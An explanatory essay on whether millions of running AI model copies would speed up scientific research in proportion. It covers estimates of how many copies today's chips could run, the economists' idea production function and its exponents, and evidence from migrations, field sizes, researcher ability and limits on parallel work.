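# Would a very large number of AI copies speed up science in proportion?

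## AI copies, and how many of them could do research

AI systems now do a good part of the work of research, including writing code, searching the literature, proposing experiments and proving theorems. In one early trial, an automated pipeline generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Raising and educating a human researcher takes about twenty-five years, but once an AI system has learned a research task, its developer can run as many copies on that task at once as the available computers allow.

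Economists, philosophers and AI developers disagree about how much a very large number of AI copies would speed up science. Some expect a century of technological progress within a decade. Others expect much of the extra work to overlap, or to be held up by steps that more thinking cannot speed up. Both groups start from the fact that AI labour is easy to multiply, so it helps to know exactly what multiplies and by how much.

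### What a copy is and what it costs

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets those numbers, at great expense. Any suitable computer can then load the file and run the model, which takes in text and produces more text in small pieces called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. An AI copy is one running instance of a model. Copies of the same model share the same weights but differ in their instructions and their context (the documents, messages and earlier results they work with). Their output also varies by chance, because the software picks each token partly at random.

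Copying an AI model's file costs almost nothing, but running each copy takes a lot of computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI, estimated in October 2025 that GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, needed between 100 and 600 billion arithmetic operations for every token. Each copy therefore uses chips and electricity for as long as it works. The computing power used to run models is called inference compute, and the amount a developer has limits how many copies it can run at once.

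With a given stock of chips, a developer must trade off how many copies run at once, how fast each one works, and how well it works, including which research tasks it can do at all. A chip that serves many copies together produces more tokens in total, but each copy generates them more slowly. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and hardware, has a benchmark that measures this tradeoff by counting how many coding agents a system can run per megawatt of power while every agent meets a minimum output speed. Raising quality can also reduce the number of copies, since a larger model usually needs more operations per token.

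"A million AI researchers" can therefore mean different things. To compare them, writers on the subject convert everything into research effort, the total thinking work that goes into research, counted in equivalent human researchers. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), informally define AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers one would have to hire to get the same contribution. Much of the uncertainty in what follows comes from this conversion.

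### The country of geniuses

In 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he used the image again in January 2026. The phrase has become the usual shorthand for as many AI copies as a country has people, each as good as an outstanding human expert.

Amodei himself named factors besides intelligence that would limit how much science such a country would produce, and the image doesn't establish the amount. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who are among the optimists, concede that experiments and equipment would slow research, but still judge a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. They argue that AI research effort would grow so fast that even steeply diminishing returns would leave a large gain.

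The obstacles to a proportional speedup are hard to measure. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, name four in AI research. Returns diminish, partly because ideas get harder to find and partly because researchers duplicate one another's work. Experiments need computing power, and training needs data. Some tasks are hard to automate. Some processes, such as long training runs, take time. The group, which includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks that progress in AI could still accelerate sharply, but calls the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. The disagreement is mostly about how large the speedup would be, since hardly anyone holds that millions of competent extra researchers would add nothing.

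### What "in proportion" means

Economists use the term elasticity for the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by one percent. If one percent more researchers speed up science by one percent, the elasticity is one and the gains are proportional, but if they speed it up by only 0.3 percent, the elasticity is 0.3.

For large changes the percentages compound, so if the elasticity stays constant at *e*, multiplying the number of researchers by *N* multiplies the speed of progress by *N* to the power *e*. With 100 times the researchers, progress goes 100 times as fast at an elasticity of 1, about 32 times as fast at 0.75 and about 4 times as fast at 0.3.

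| Elasticity | Twice the researchers | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times the speed | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 4 times | 16 times |

When a laboratory doubles its staff, the difference between an exponent of 0.75 and one of 0.3 is hard to notice. With 10,000 times the staff, however, an exponent of 0.75 gives a thousandfold speed-up, while 0.3 gives a sixteenfold one. So people who agree about AI copies and disagree only modestly about how research works can make very different forecasts.

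Even a low elasticity can imply a large effect. At 0.3, a workforce a hundred times larger would do forty years' work in ten. This assumes that the elasticity stays constant, however. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have checked models of this kind against growth rates of a few percent a year, far below the jumps considered here.

### How many copies today's chips could run

Nobody publishes a count of AI copies, so people estimate it by dividing the number of tokens a developer's chips can produce in a day by the number that correspond to one person's day of work.

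In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's inference compute was equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 10^25 operations a day. At GPT-5's compute per token, that would produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate based on the number of ChatGPT messages gave about 20 trillion, and combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion.

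The divisor, the number of tokens equivalent to a day of human work, is much less certain. One approach starts from the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute. Eight hours at that rate comes to about 240,000 tokens, which would give OpenAI 80 million digital workers. But a token of GPT-5's output may not be equivalent to a token of human thinking. The other approach measures how many tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks of known length. It typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day would therefore take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

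An older method ignores tokens and divides the chips' computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, OpenAI's chips in 2025 matched only about 100,000 brains, roughly a seventieth of the token estimate. The token method seems more reliable because it is based on how many tokens models use on real tasks, whereas the brain's computing power is a guess. However, its estimate of 7 million workers applies only to tasks the AI can already do, and the number is zero for tasks it can't.

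Chan and colleagues repeat the division for research. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. They base the number of tokens in a researcher's day on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems on which models and human experts have competed. Models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing gives 10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7, or 20 million researchers. In the paper's supplement, they allow for a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. In the main text, they claim only "at least millions" of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading AI companies now employ.

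The calculation counts how much a model writes during a researcher's working day, but it does not show that this writing is as valuable as a top researcher's day of work. When Forethought reviewed the same benchmark in early 2025, the best systems matched experts only up to a time limit of about four hours. Models have improved a good deal since, but the phrase "top human researchers" still depends on the assumption, which Chan and colleagues state openly, that expert-level AI systems will cost about as much to run as today's systems. If expert-level systems need ten times as many tokens because they reason longer before answering, the estimate falls from 20 million to 2 million.

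The figure also includes all of the company's inference compute. In practice those chips serve paying customers, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. On the central estimate, a developer that gave a tenth of its capacity to research would have 2 million copies. AI research also needs chips for experiments.

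The worldwide numbers are larger. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated that the world's AI chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model of the kind behind today's coding tools. They used projected shipments for 2025 through 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, the component that currently limits AI chip production, to calculate how many chips could be made, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Agents run around the clock, so each supplies about as many hours a week as four full-time employees, and the total equals the hours of 140 to 700 million workers. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, supplying the hours of 8 billion workers.

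Li and Bye count only hours of work. They note that agents can work much faster than people but that the quality varies, and they don't claim that an agent's hour is as good as a person's. Data centres may also take time to bring the chips into use. No single company would have a workforce this large, because Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI.

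The natural yardstick is the number of human researchers, which Forethought puts at roughly ten million worldwide.

| Estimate | Chips counted | Human equivalents | Compared with ten million researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by brain computing power | OpenAI, 2025 | about 100,000 | 0.01 times |
| Epoch AI, by tokens | OpenAI, 2025 | 7 million (0.4 to 300 million) | 0.7 times |
| Chan and colleagues, by tokens | OpenAI, all inference compute | 20 million (2 to 200 million) | 2 times |
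| Li and Bye, by working hours, top models | worldwide, made 2025 to 2027 | 140 to 700 million | 14 to 70 times |
| Li and Bye, by working hours, cheaper model | worldwide, made 2025 to 2027 | 8 billion | 800 times |

If one developer's 20 million copies were spread over all of science, they would triple a workforce of ten million. Progress would then be three times as fast at an elasticity of one, 2.3 times at 0.75 and 1.4 times at 0.3, before accounting for any other obstacles. The effect would be much larger if the same copies were concentrated on one field, such as AI research. Epoch AI counted on the order of 10,000 employees at the frontier AI companies in 2025, many of them not researchers. Adding 20 million copies would increase that number about two-thousandfold, which would make progress about 300 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.75 and 10 times as fast at 0.3.

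### How fast the number grows

The number of AI copies today matters less than how fast it grows, if the growth is anything like what Forethought describes. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that growth by multiplying two trends. The first is efficiency, meaning how much work a given amount of computing power yields on tasks that AI can already do. In late 2022 GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens. By early 2025 a faster model with a better score on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04, a 500-fold fall in under three years, which they round to a factor of 10 a year. The second is the physical stock of inference compute, which they estimate grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Together these give an "AI population" that grows 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent.

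Later data support each of the two factors separately. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a September 2026 report that found the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

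Multiplying the two trends is less safe, because it counts some of the same improvement twice. A price can fall because the model needs fewer operations per token or because each operation has become cheaper. Chan and colleagues note that part of the decline in prices came from better hardware, and cheaper hardware also helps to explain why the stock of computing power grows so quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse have a second argument for their factor of 10 that doesn't rely on prices. Better algorithms and larger training runs together raise "effective" training compute more than tenfold a year, and each doubling of it very roughly halves the computation needed to run a model at a fixed level of ability. That is a rule of thumb, so 25 is still a rough figure.

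Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. This figure combines chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs models, so it counts only hardware and leaves out the gains from better models. It is therefore comparable to Forethought's 2.5, and nearly twice as high, but not to the much higher figures that include those gains.

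This is because a chip has to fetch the model's weights and the copy's accumulated context from memory to produce each token, and on long tasks the fetching often takes longer than the arithmetic. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore rates chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by raw speed. Raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold over the same year. Newer chips are better suited to agents than their arithmetic speed alone would suggest.

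The 25-fold figure applies to copies of constant quality. If a developer could run a million copies at some level of ability this year, it could run 25 million at that same level next year. Developers seldom use the gain that way. Forethought observes that people mostly use models close to the frontier, so much of the progress goes into making copies better. If each year's best model costs about as much to run as last year's best did, the number of *best* copies grows only with the hardware, by a factor nearer 5 than 25, while each copy becomes more able. MacAskill and Moorhouse believe that a smarter copy is often worth more than the several older ones it displaces.

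Even the slower rate is far higher than 4 percent. If one developer started with Chan and colleagues' figure of 20 million copies and the number grew 4.6-fold a year, it would reach a hundred times the number of human researchers in the world in about two and a half years. At 25-fold growth, this would take fifteen months. Neither rate can last indefinitely, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect limits on power supply and chip production to slow growth within a decade. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year in the ten years after it matches human research effort.

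The use of AI copies in research is for now rising faster than any of these rates. According to Epoch AI, coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month by October 2026. At that rate, it would increase about four-thousandfold in a year. The supply of chips cannot grow that fast, so much of the increase has to come from moving existing capacity into research, and growth will slow as less capacity is left to move.

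## How researcher numbers relate to the pace of discovery

AI copies could multiply research effort several-fold a year, whereas human research effort has grown by about 4 percent a year for most of a century. Economists have used the record of what those extra researchers added to explain economic growth, and many forecasts about AI copies use a formula from their work.

### The idea production function

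The formula gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Economists call this equation the idea production function. *A* is the level of technology, which in studies of whole economies usually means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given quantity of labour and equipment. *S* is the number of researchers or, more generally, the research effort. The constant α only sets the units, so it drops out when we compare different numbers of researchers.

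Most of the disagreement is about the two exponents. The duplication exponent, λ, is roughly the percentage by which the growth rate rises when the number of researchers working at once rises by 1%. It falls below 1 when researchers repeat one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". The difficulty exponent, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances, an effect economists call "fishing out". If β is 2.4, a doubling of technology cuts the growth rate that the same number of researchers can produce to less than a fifth of what it was.

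The formula goes back to Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Five years earlier Paul Romer had published a model, later part of the work that won him a Nobel Prize, in which the growth rate was simply proportional to the number of researchers. In the notation above, Romer had set λ to 1 and β to 0. Jones pointed out that the number of researchers in rich countries had risen several-fold since the middle of the century while growth had not risen at all. He kept Romer's structure but let both exponents take other values. (Jones wrote the equation for the amount of new technology rather than its growth rate, with an exponent φ on the existing stock. The two versions are equivalent, and β equals 1 − φ.)

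When β is above zero, technology (A) can grow at a steady rate only if the number of researchers (S) keeps growing. The rise in S^λ must exactly offset the fall in A^(−β), which happens when technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of researchers. With λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and 4 percent more researchers every year, technology grows by 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4 = 1.25 percent a year, close to the rate seen in rich economies.

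It also follows that a single jump in the number of researchers gives a speed-up that fades. Suppose the number rises a hundredfold overnight and stays there. At λ = 0.75, technology at first grows 32 times as fast as before. But new ideas become harder to find as technology advances, and by the tenth year growth is down to about three times the old rate. Over the decade, technology makes about 78 years' worth of normal progress, a quarter of what the initial rate would have produced if it had lasted. So a speed-up calculated from λ alone holds only at the start, and afterwards the pace depends on whether the number of copies keeps growing.

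### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the formula, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, to estimate what it would take to make a century of technological progress in ten years. They count a century of progress as a hundred years of growth at the normal rate of 1.25 percent a year, which makes technology about 3.5 times as advanced.

Progress has to run at ten times its normal rate, so S^0.75 must rise tenfold, which takes an immediate increase in the number of researchers by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Technology then advances by 12.5 percent a year instead of 1.25, so ideas get harder to find ten times as quickly, and the number of researchers has to grow by 40 percent a year instead of 4 to maintain the pace. Ten years of 40 percent growth is a factor of about 29. Combined with the initial jump, that gives 21.5 × 29, or about 620 times the original number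 by the end of the decade. If research effort grows smoothly, without the initial jump, Forethought finds that it has to roughly double every year.

The figure of 620 is low because it compounds the growth once a year, while the formula works continuously. In an ordinary century of 4 percent annual growth, the number of researchers rises about fiftyfold, and the pace of progress only holds steady. Fitting that century's progress into a decade takes the same fiftyfold rise to keep up with the difficulty, multiplied by the 21.5-fold rise for the speed, or a factor of over a thousand.

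The correction hardly affects the conclusion, because AI research effort is expected to grow by so much more. In Forethought's conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year, which makes it ten million times larger over the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that technology would end the decade about 50 times as advanced, equivalent to over 300 years of progress at the normal rate. Solving the equation continuously gives closer to 280 years of progress, with the first hundred achieved in about five and a half years.

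This depends less on λ than one might expect. The table shows the conservative scenario for other values of λ, with β changed in the same proportion so that the formula still fits the historical growth rate of 1.25 percent.

| λ | β | Researchers needed for ten times the speed at once | Progress in the conservative decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 times as many | about 310 years' worth |
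| 0.75 | 2.4 | 21.5 times | about 280 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 100 times | about 220 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | over 2,000 times | about 120 |

Even if λ is 0.3, the decade brings more than a century of progress, so someone who accepts the formula and the growth in AI research effort can't reject the conclusion just by choosing a pessimistic λ. The calculation can still be challenged for assuming that thinking is the only input to research and that λ stays constant as the number of researchers grows, when it may well fall at very large numbers. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed the economic models and concluded that automating research alone could speed up growth if the automated research can run largely in parallel, but could leave growth bounded if it can't.

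The result here depends mostly on the growth in AI research effort. The exponents matter much more for a modest, one-off increase. If one developer's copies tripled the world's research workforce and it then stayed that size, a λ of 0.75 would give about 17 years' worth of progress in the following decade.

### Twenty times the effort for the same progress

The value of 2.4 for β comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the most cited study of the subject. They measured research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. This effective number is total research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, so it counts equipment as well as people.

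Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The pace held for decades, but they found that keeping it up took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips had fallen by the same factor. They found a similar decline in the other industries, products and firms they examined. In the economy as a whole, the effective number of researchers has risen roughly 20-fold since 1930, while technology has kept improving at about the same rate.

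This rules out proportional gains of the kind in Romer's model, where 20 times the researchers would have meant 20 times the growth. It doesn't settle how much AI copies would add, because the same record fits two different explanations. Researchers may have duplicated little of each other's work while ideas became a lot harder to find, or much of the added effort may have gone into duplicated work while ideas became only somewhat harder to find. Researcher numbers rose fairly steadily throughout, so the effects of duplication and difficulty grew together, and the totals determine only the ratio of λ to β. If λ is 1, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.1 for 1930 to 2015. If λ is 0.75, β falls to 2.4.

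The value of λ is therefore an assumption. Bloom and colleagues used 0.75, Forethought follows them, and MacAskill and Moorhouse describe it as conservative. They also cite earlier work by Jones and John Williams that gives some evidence for a value above 0.5. The split between crowding and difficulty has seldom mattered much for human research policy, because the workforce grows slowly. But millions of AI copies could arrive within a year or two, before ideas have had time to get harder to find, and λ would then determine the size of the first jump in the pace of discovery.

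Some economists doubt that ideas are getting harder to find. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American policy research organisation, describes one such study. Teresa Fort and colleagues examined more than four decades of data on the research spending, patents and growth of American businesses. They found that firms got, if anything, more ideas per dollar of research than before, and that an idea contributed about as much to a firm's growth as it used to. They attributed the slowdown in growth to a downward trend common to all firms, with or without new ideas. EIG suggests this trend may be due to ideas spreading more slowly between firms, an ageing population and political protection of large incumbents.

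If Fort and colleagues are right, AI copies would find new ideas more easily than the figures of Bloom and colleagues imply, but less of the gain would show up in the economy. Patents are a doubtful measure of new ideas, though, because a firm can take out more of them while each one covers a smaller advance. Computer chips avoid this problem because transistors per chip is a physical quantity, and research productivity in chips has declined steeply.

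Other growth theorists accept the numbers but explain them differently. They argue that a larger population develops a wider range of products, so the number of researchers per product may hardly rise even as the total grows rapidly. If so, some of the added research effort went into widening the range of products instead of speeding up progress on each one. A large group of AI copies working on a narrow range of problems might then do better than the aggregate record suggests, unless each problem has its own limit on how many researchers it can use.

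### What larger populations and migrations show

Totals for one economy over one century can't separate the effects of crowding from those of difficulty, so it makes sense to look for cases where the number of researchers changed for an outside reason.

The longest such record, in Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), runs from one million BC to 1990. Kremer assumed that each person has a certain chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention, so more people means faster technological progress. For most of history, better technology also meant more food and so more people. The model therefore predicts that the population's growth rate should be proportional to its size, and Kremer found that it roughly was until birth rates fell in the twentieth century.

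Kremer also used a natural experiment. When the ice age ended, rising seas cut the inhabited world into regions with little or no contact. Eurasia and Africa together held the most people, followed by the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. When Europeans reconnected these regions after 1500, their levels of technology followed the same order. Eurasia had the most advanced technology, Tasmania had very simple tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

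This is good evidence that more people eventually leads to more inventions. But it comes from five regions that differed in much besides population, over thousands of years when hardly anyone was a full-time researcher. The regions would also have ranked the same whether the elasticity was 0.5 or 1.

Migrations of scientists offer more direct evidence. Forethought cites two studies of them to support its claim that more researchers produce more research, though the studies reach rather different conclusions. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger (2014) studied chemists who fled to the United States after the Nazis dismissed Jewish scientists in 1933. They compared patenting by American inventors in the émigrés' research fields with patenting in the fields of German chemists who had stayed in Germany. Patenting rose by 31 percent in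 the émigrés' fields. Most of the increase came from Americans new to those fields, since the inventors already working there did not become noticeably more productive.

George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found no evidence that an influx of Soviet mathematicians had greatly increased the total output of American mathematics. More than a thousand Soviet mathematicians emigrated after 1992, many of them to the United States. Soviet mathematics had developed in relative isolation and was strong in some subfields and weak in others, so Borjas and Doran could compare Americans whose work overlapped with that of the newcomers with Americans whose work did not. Those with overlapping work published less, were more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing, and were less likely to write a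 highly cited paper. The newcomers' own papers made up for the papers these Americans no longer wrote.

Taken at face value, the Soviet case implies a λ near zero in the short run. This probably doesn't carry over to AI. The number of university posts and journal pages hardly changed when the Soviet mathematicians arrived, so each post that went to one of them left one fewer for Americans. AI copies don't compete for professorships, although they do compete for the attention of referees and readers.

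The German chemists, however, brought expertise that American chemistry had lacked, so the 31 percent reflects their knowledge as well as their numbers. A thousand copies of a model have no expertise that a single copy lacks. The chemists' effect is therefore better evidence about adding a new kind of researcher to a field than about adding many of the same kind.

### Large fields and small ones

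Another way to look for crowding is to compare scientific fields of different sizes. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) used 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects to study what happens to new work when a field publishes very many papers in a year.

"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" reports that as a field grows, citations concentrate on papers that are already famous. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited one percent of papers received 8.6 percent of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7 percent, while the share of the less-cited half fell from 43.7 percent to about 20 percent. The list of leading papers also changes less from year to year in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers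 and the next year's is 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in a field with 100,000.

Chu and Evans offer two explanations. Readers and reviewers with too much to read place each new paper by its relation to well-known ones, which puts unfamiliar ideas at a disadvantage. When many new ideas arrive together, they also compete for attention before any of them can spread. Papers that reached the most-cited 0.1 percent in small fields gathered readers slowly and took a median of nine years to get there, while those that did so in the largest fields took less than a year.

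The most useful result on proportional gains is that the share of disruptive papers falls steeply with the size of the field. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without also citing the older work it drew on, which suggests that it replaced that work instead of adding to it. Multiplying the share by the number of papers in a field gives a rough count of its disruptive papers.

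| Papers a year in the field | Disruptive papers | Papers in the top 5 percent for disruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49%, or 490 | 8.8%, or 88 |
| 10,000 | 27%, or 2,700 | 3.6%, or 360 |
| 100,000 | 13%, or 13,000 | 0.6%, or 600 |

Larger fields still produce more disruptive work in total. A field with a hundred times as many papers has about 27 times as many disruptive papers (an elasticity of roughly 0.7) and about 7 times as many highly disruptive ones (roughly 0.4). The first elasticity happens to be close to the value of λ that economists assume. The second is less encouraging for a very large research workforce, particularly because the last tenfold increase in papers raised the number of highly disruptive ones by only two-thirds.

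I would not lean hard on either number.

Chu and Evans count papers, not researchers, and citations record what other scientists noticed, which may not be what was most valuable. Large fields also tend to be old, with the easy discoveries made long ago. Chu and Evans found that size had an effect beyond that of time, but they say their analysis can't rule out other causes. The crowding they describe also mostly affects which papers get read, so a large field may produce as many good ideas per researcher as a small one without other scientists noticing them.

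### Why there are not a thousand Newtons

A popular argument against proportional gains compares the number of great thinkers in the past and present with the number of people. About 600 million people were alive in 1700, and one of them was Isaac Newton. Today there are more than eight billion, far more of them have an education, and some ten million do research for a living. If genius and effort scaled with numbers, there should be dozens of living scientists of Newton's stature, or thousands if one counts by the number of researchers, but hardly anyone thinks there are. Classical Athens is an even stronger example, since it produced Plato and taught Aristotle with perhaps a few hundred intellectuals.

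The argument matters for AI because forecasts often assume the opposite. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a planet with a million times the Earth's population. If a Newton or an Einstein appears once in every ten billion people, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once, and Bostrom expected new ideas to come very quickly. A sceptic can answer that the number of researchers on Earth has already grown, though on a smaller scale, and that discovery sped up little as a result.

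One reply is that Newton had already made the easy discoveries, and nobody can discover universal gravitation a second time. The easy discoveries in a new field also run out within a few years. In 2004 Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov used adhesive tape to isolate graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and their simple electrical measurements led to a Nobel Prize. Within a decade, physicists in the field had to stack clean sheets of graphene and boron nitride and place wires on them with great precision to get a publishable result. They may have been as good as Geim and Novoselov, but the simple experiments had already been done. In the formula this is a high β, which is compatible with a λ of 1.

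Fame is also relative, so people remember roughly the one or two names that stood out most in each generation, however large the population. The number of Newtons would then stay flat even if the amount of first-rate science had risen a hundredfold. The findings of Chu and Evans fit this well, because in large fields the famous papers stay famous and it is hard for new ones to become famous. There is also a selection effect, since people bring up Athens and seventeenth-century England because those places had Aristotle and Newton, and rarely mention the many places of similar size that had no one comparable.

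Discovery may also have slowed because scientists now have more to learn before they can contribute, which the economist Benjamin Jones called the burden of knowledge in 2009. As a field grows, researchers train for longer, specialise more narrowly and need larger teams, so each has less time and breadth for original work. This burden may not affect AI copies in the same way, if at all, because every copy starts with everything the model has learned.

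Sceptics can accept all of this and still blame the organisation of science, which may fail to recognise or use most of what it produces. Taken to the extreme, this view implies that science could shrink to its size in 1700 and keep making discoveries at today's rate. It's hard to believe that a few thousand people could have sequenced genomes, built particle accelerators and developed vaccines at the pace of the past fifty years. The absence of a thousand Newtons shows that outstanding reputations don't multiply with the number of researchers, but it is weak evidence about how much discoveries increase with that number.

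### Falling ability among human researchers

Extra researchers may also have added less than expected because research drew in less able people as it expanded. This matters for AI because copies would not become less able as their number grew.

If the most able people tend to go into research first, later recruits will lower the average ability of researchers. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) tried to measure this effect for the United States, where the number of researchers rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017 and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent.

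Ekerdt and Wu used earnings to infer how research ability changed over sixty years, because nobody has a direct measure of it. In surveys that followed the same people over time, researchers who left for other work had been earning about 8 percent less than those who stayed. This suggests that people on the margin of a research career are less able than the typical researcher. When college education spread from about a tenth of workers to more than a third, earnings among graduates also became more unequal, as one would expect if colleges were admitting more people of lower ability. Ekerdt and Wu built a model of who goes to college and who becomes a researcher, and fitted it to these patterns. In the model, the average ability of researchers fell by 49 percent, almost entirely because college education expanded.

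On that estimate, a sixfold increase in researchers raised research effort only about threefold. The same record of progress then implies that the difficulty of finding ideas rose much more slowly than the headcount suggests. If technology grew by 1.5 percent a year, Ekerdt and Wu's correction raises φ from −0.72 to 0.07, which lowers β from 1.72 to 0.93. Research effort would then have to rise about 1.9-fold, instead of 3.3-fold, to keep growth steady each time technology doubles.

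The size of the decline is less certain than its direction. The model attributes the whole rise in earnings inequality among graduates to ability, although pay can become more unequal for many other reasons. Ekerdt and Wu checked the result against an independent study of graduate wages and found a similar effect. They also cite a Danish reform that expanded doctoral places, after which the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially.

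The supplement to the later version, Ekerdt and Wu (2026), *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, adds evidence from American patents. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had about 43 percent fewer citations early in their careers than those who started in the 1980s, after adjustment for patent year. Ekerdt and Wu note that the burden of knowledge could explain some of this drop, since inventors may now need more experience before they do their best work.

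MacAskill and Moorhouse read Ekerdt and Wu's 2024 paper as showing that about half of what looks like duplication is really falling ability, and conclude that λ for AI copies should be closer to 1. Ekerdt and Wu don't quite say this. They distinguish the decline in ability from a λ below 1, because ability falls when research takes a larger share of the workforce, while duplication depends on the absolute number of researchers. They therefore apply their correction to β.

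The millionth copy of an AI model is exactly as able as the first, so history understates how much adding copies would speed up discovery. If falling ability among human recruits accounts for half of the gap between a λ of 0.75 and 1, λ for copies would be about 0.875, and a tenfold speed-up would take 14 times as many researchers instead of 21.5. But human recruits differ from one another in training and outlook, whereas copies with the same weights may think of the same things more often, which would lower λ again.

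## Which research can be done in parallel

Some steps in research have to wait for the result of an earlier step, so adding researchers can't speed up progress without limit. The idea production function leaves out this limit because it applies the same λ to a workforce of any size. With λ at 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.7 times as fast, whether the number rises from a hundred to two hundred or from a billion to two billion. The function therefore implies that a large enough workforce could make technology advance at any speed.

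### The robot factory

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) gives the example of a robot factory that wants to make its robots faster or more cheaply. However many of today's engineers join the team, the factory won't be twice as productive ten minutes later. Someone has to find a possible improvement, put it in place and test it, and the team will probably need several rounds of this before the factory is much more productive. Work is serial when its steps must wait for earlier results, however many workers there are.

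Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes how serial work limits the speedup from adding workers. If a tenth of a job is serial, a hundred workers finish it about nine times as fast as one worker, and a million finish it just under ten times as fast. The time spent on the other nine tenths shrinks to almost nothing, but the serial tenth takes as long as before.

Better tools can reduce how much of a job is serial. With an accurate simulator of the production line, the engineers could test many changes at the same time instead of stopping the line for each one.

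Even work without serial steps doesn't always divide well. A company that doubles everything it uses to make robots can make at least twice as many, because it can build a second factory like the first. But two research teams that do the same work produce the same blueprint twice, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they have different useful things to do and someone can combine the results.

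Many researchers can work in parallel by trying different approaches to the same problem. RAND, an American research institute, concluded in the 1950s that the US Air Force could often develop technology most efficiently by running parallel projects in the early, cheaper stages. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, modeled how many projects to run and found that the case for this strategy was clearest when the technical advance sought was large.

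The size of the advance matters because it affects how likely each attempt is to succeed. Suppose each approach has an independent one-in-ten chance of success. Ten attempts then give a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and fifty give over 99 percent, so another million copies would add almost nothing. If each approach has a one-in-a-million chance, a million attempts give a 63 percent chance. Very large numbers of copies are therefore most useful when each approach is unlikely to succeed, provided that a million different approaches exist and each takes few resources to try.

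### A ceiling on useful effort

Trammell adds a new input to the standard model, which he calls parallelization technology. It covers the tools and methods that let more researchers divide, coordinate and recombine their work. The factory simulator is one example, and software that lets a team of AI agents work on one project is another. If *S* is the raw research effort and *P* is the amount of effort that the current parallelization technology can absorb, then

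useful research effort = the smaller of *S* and *P*

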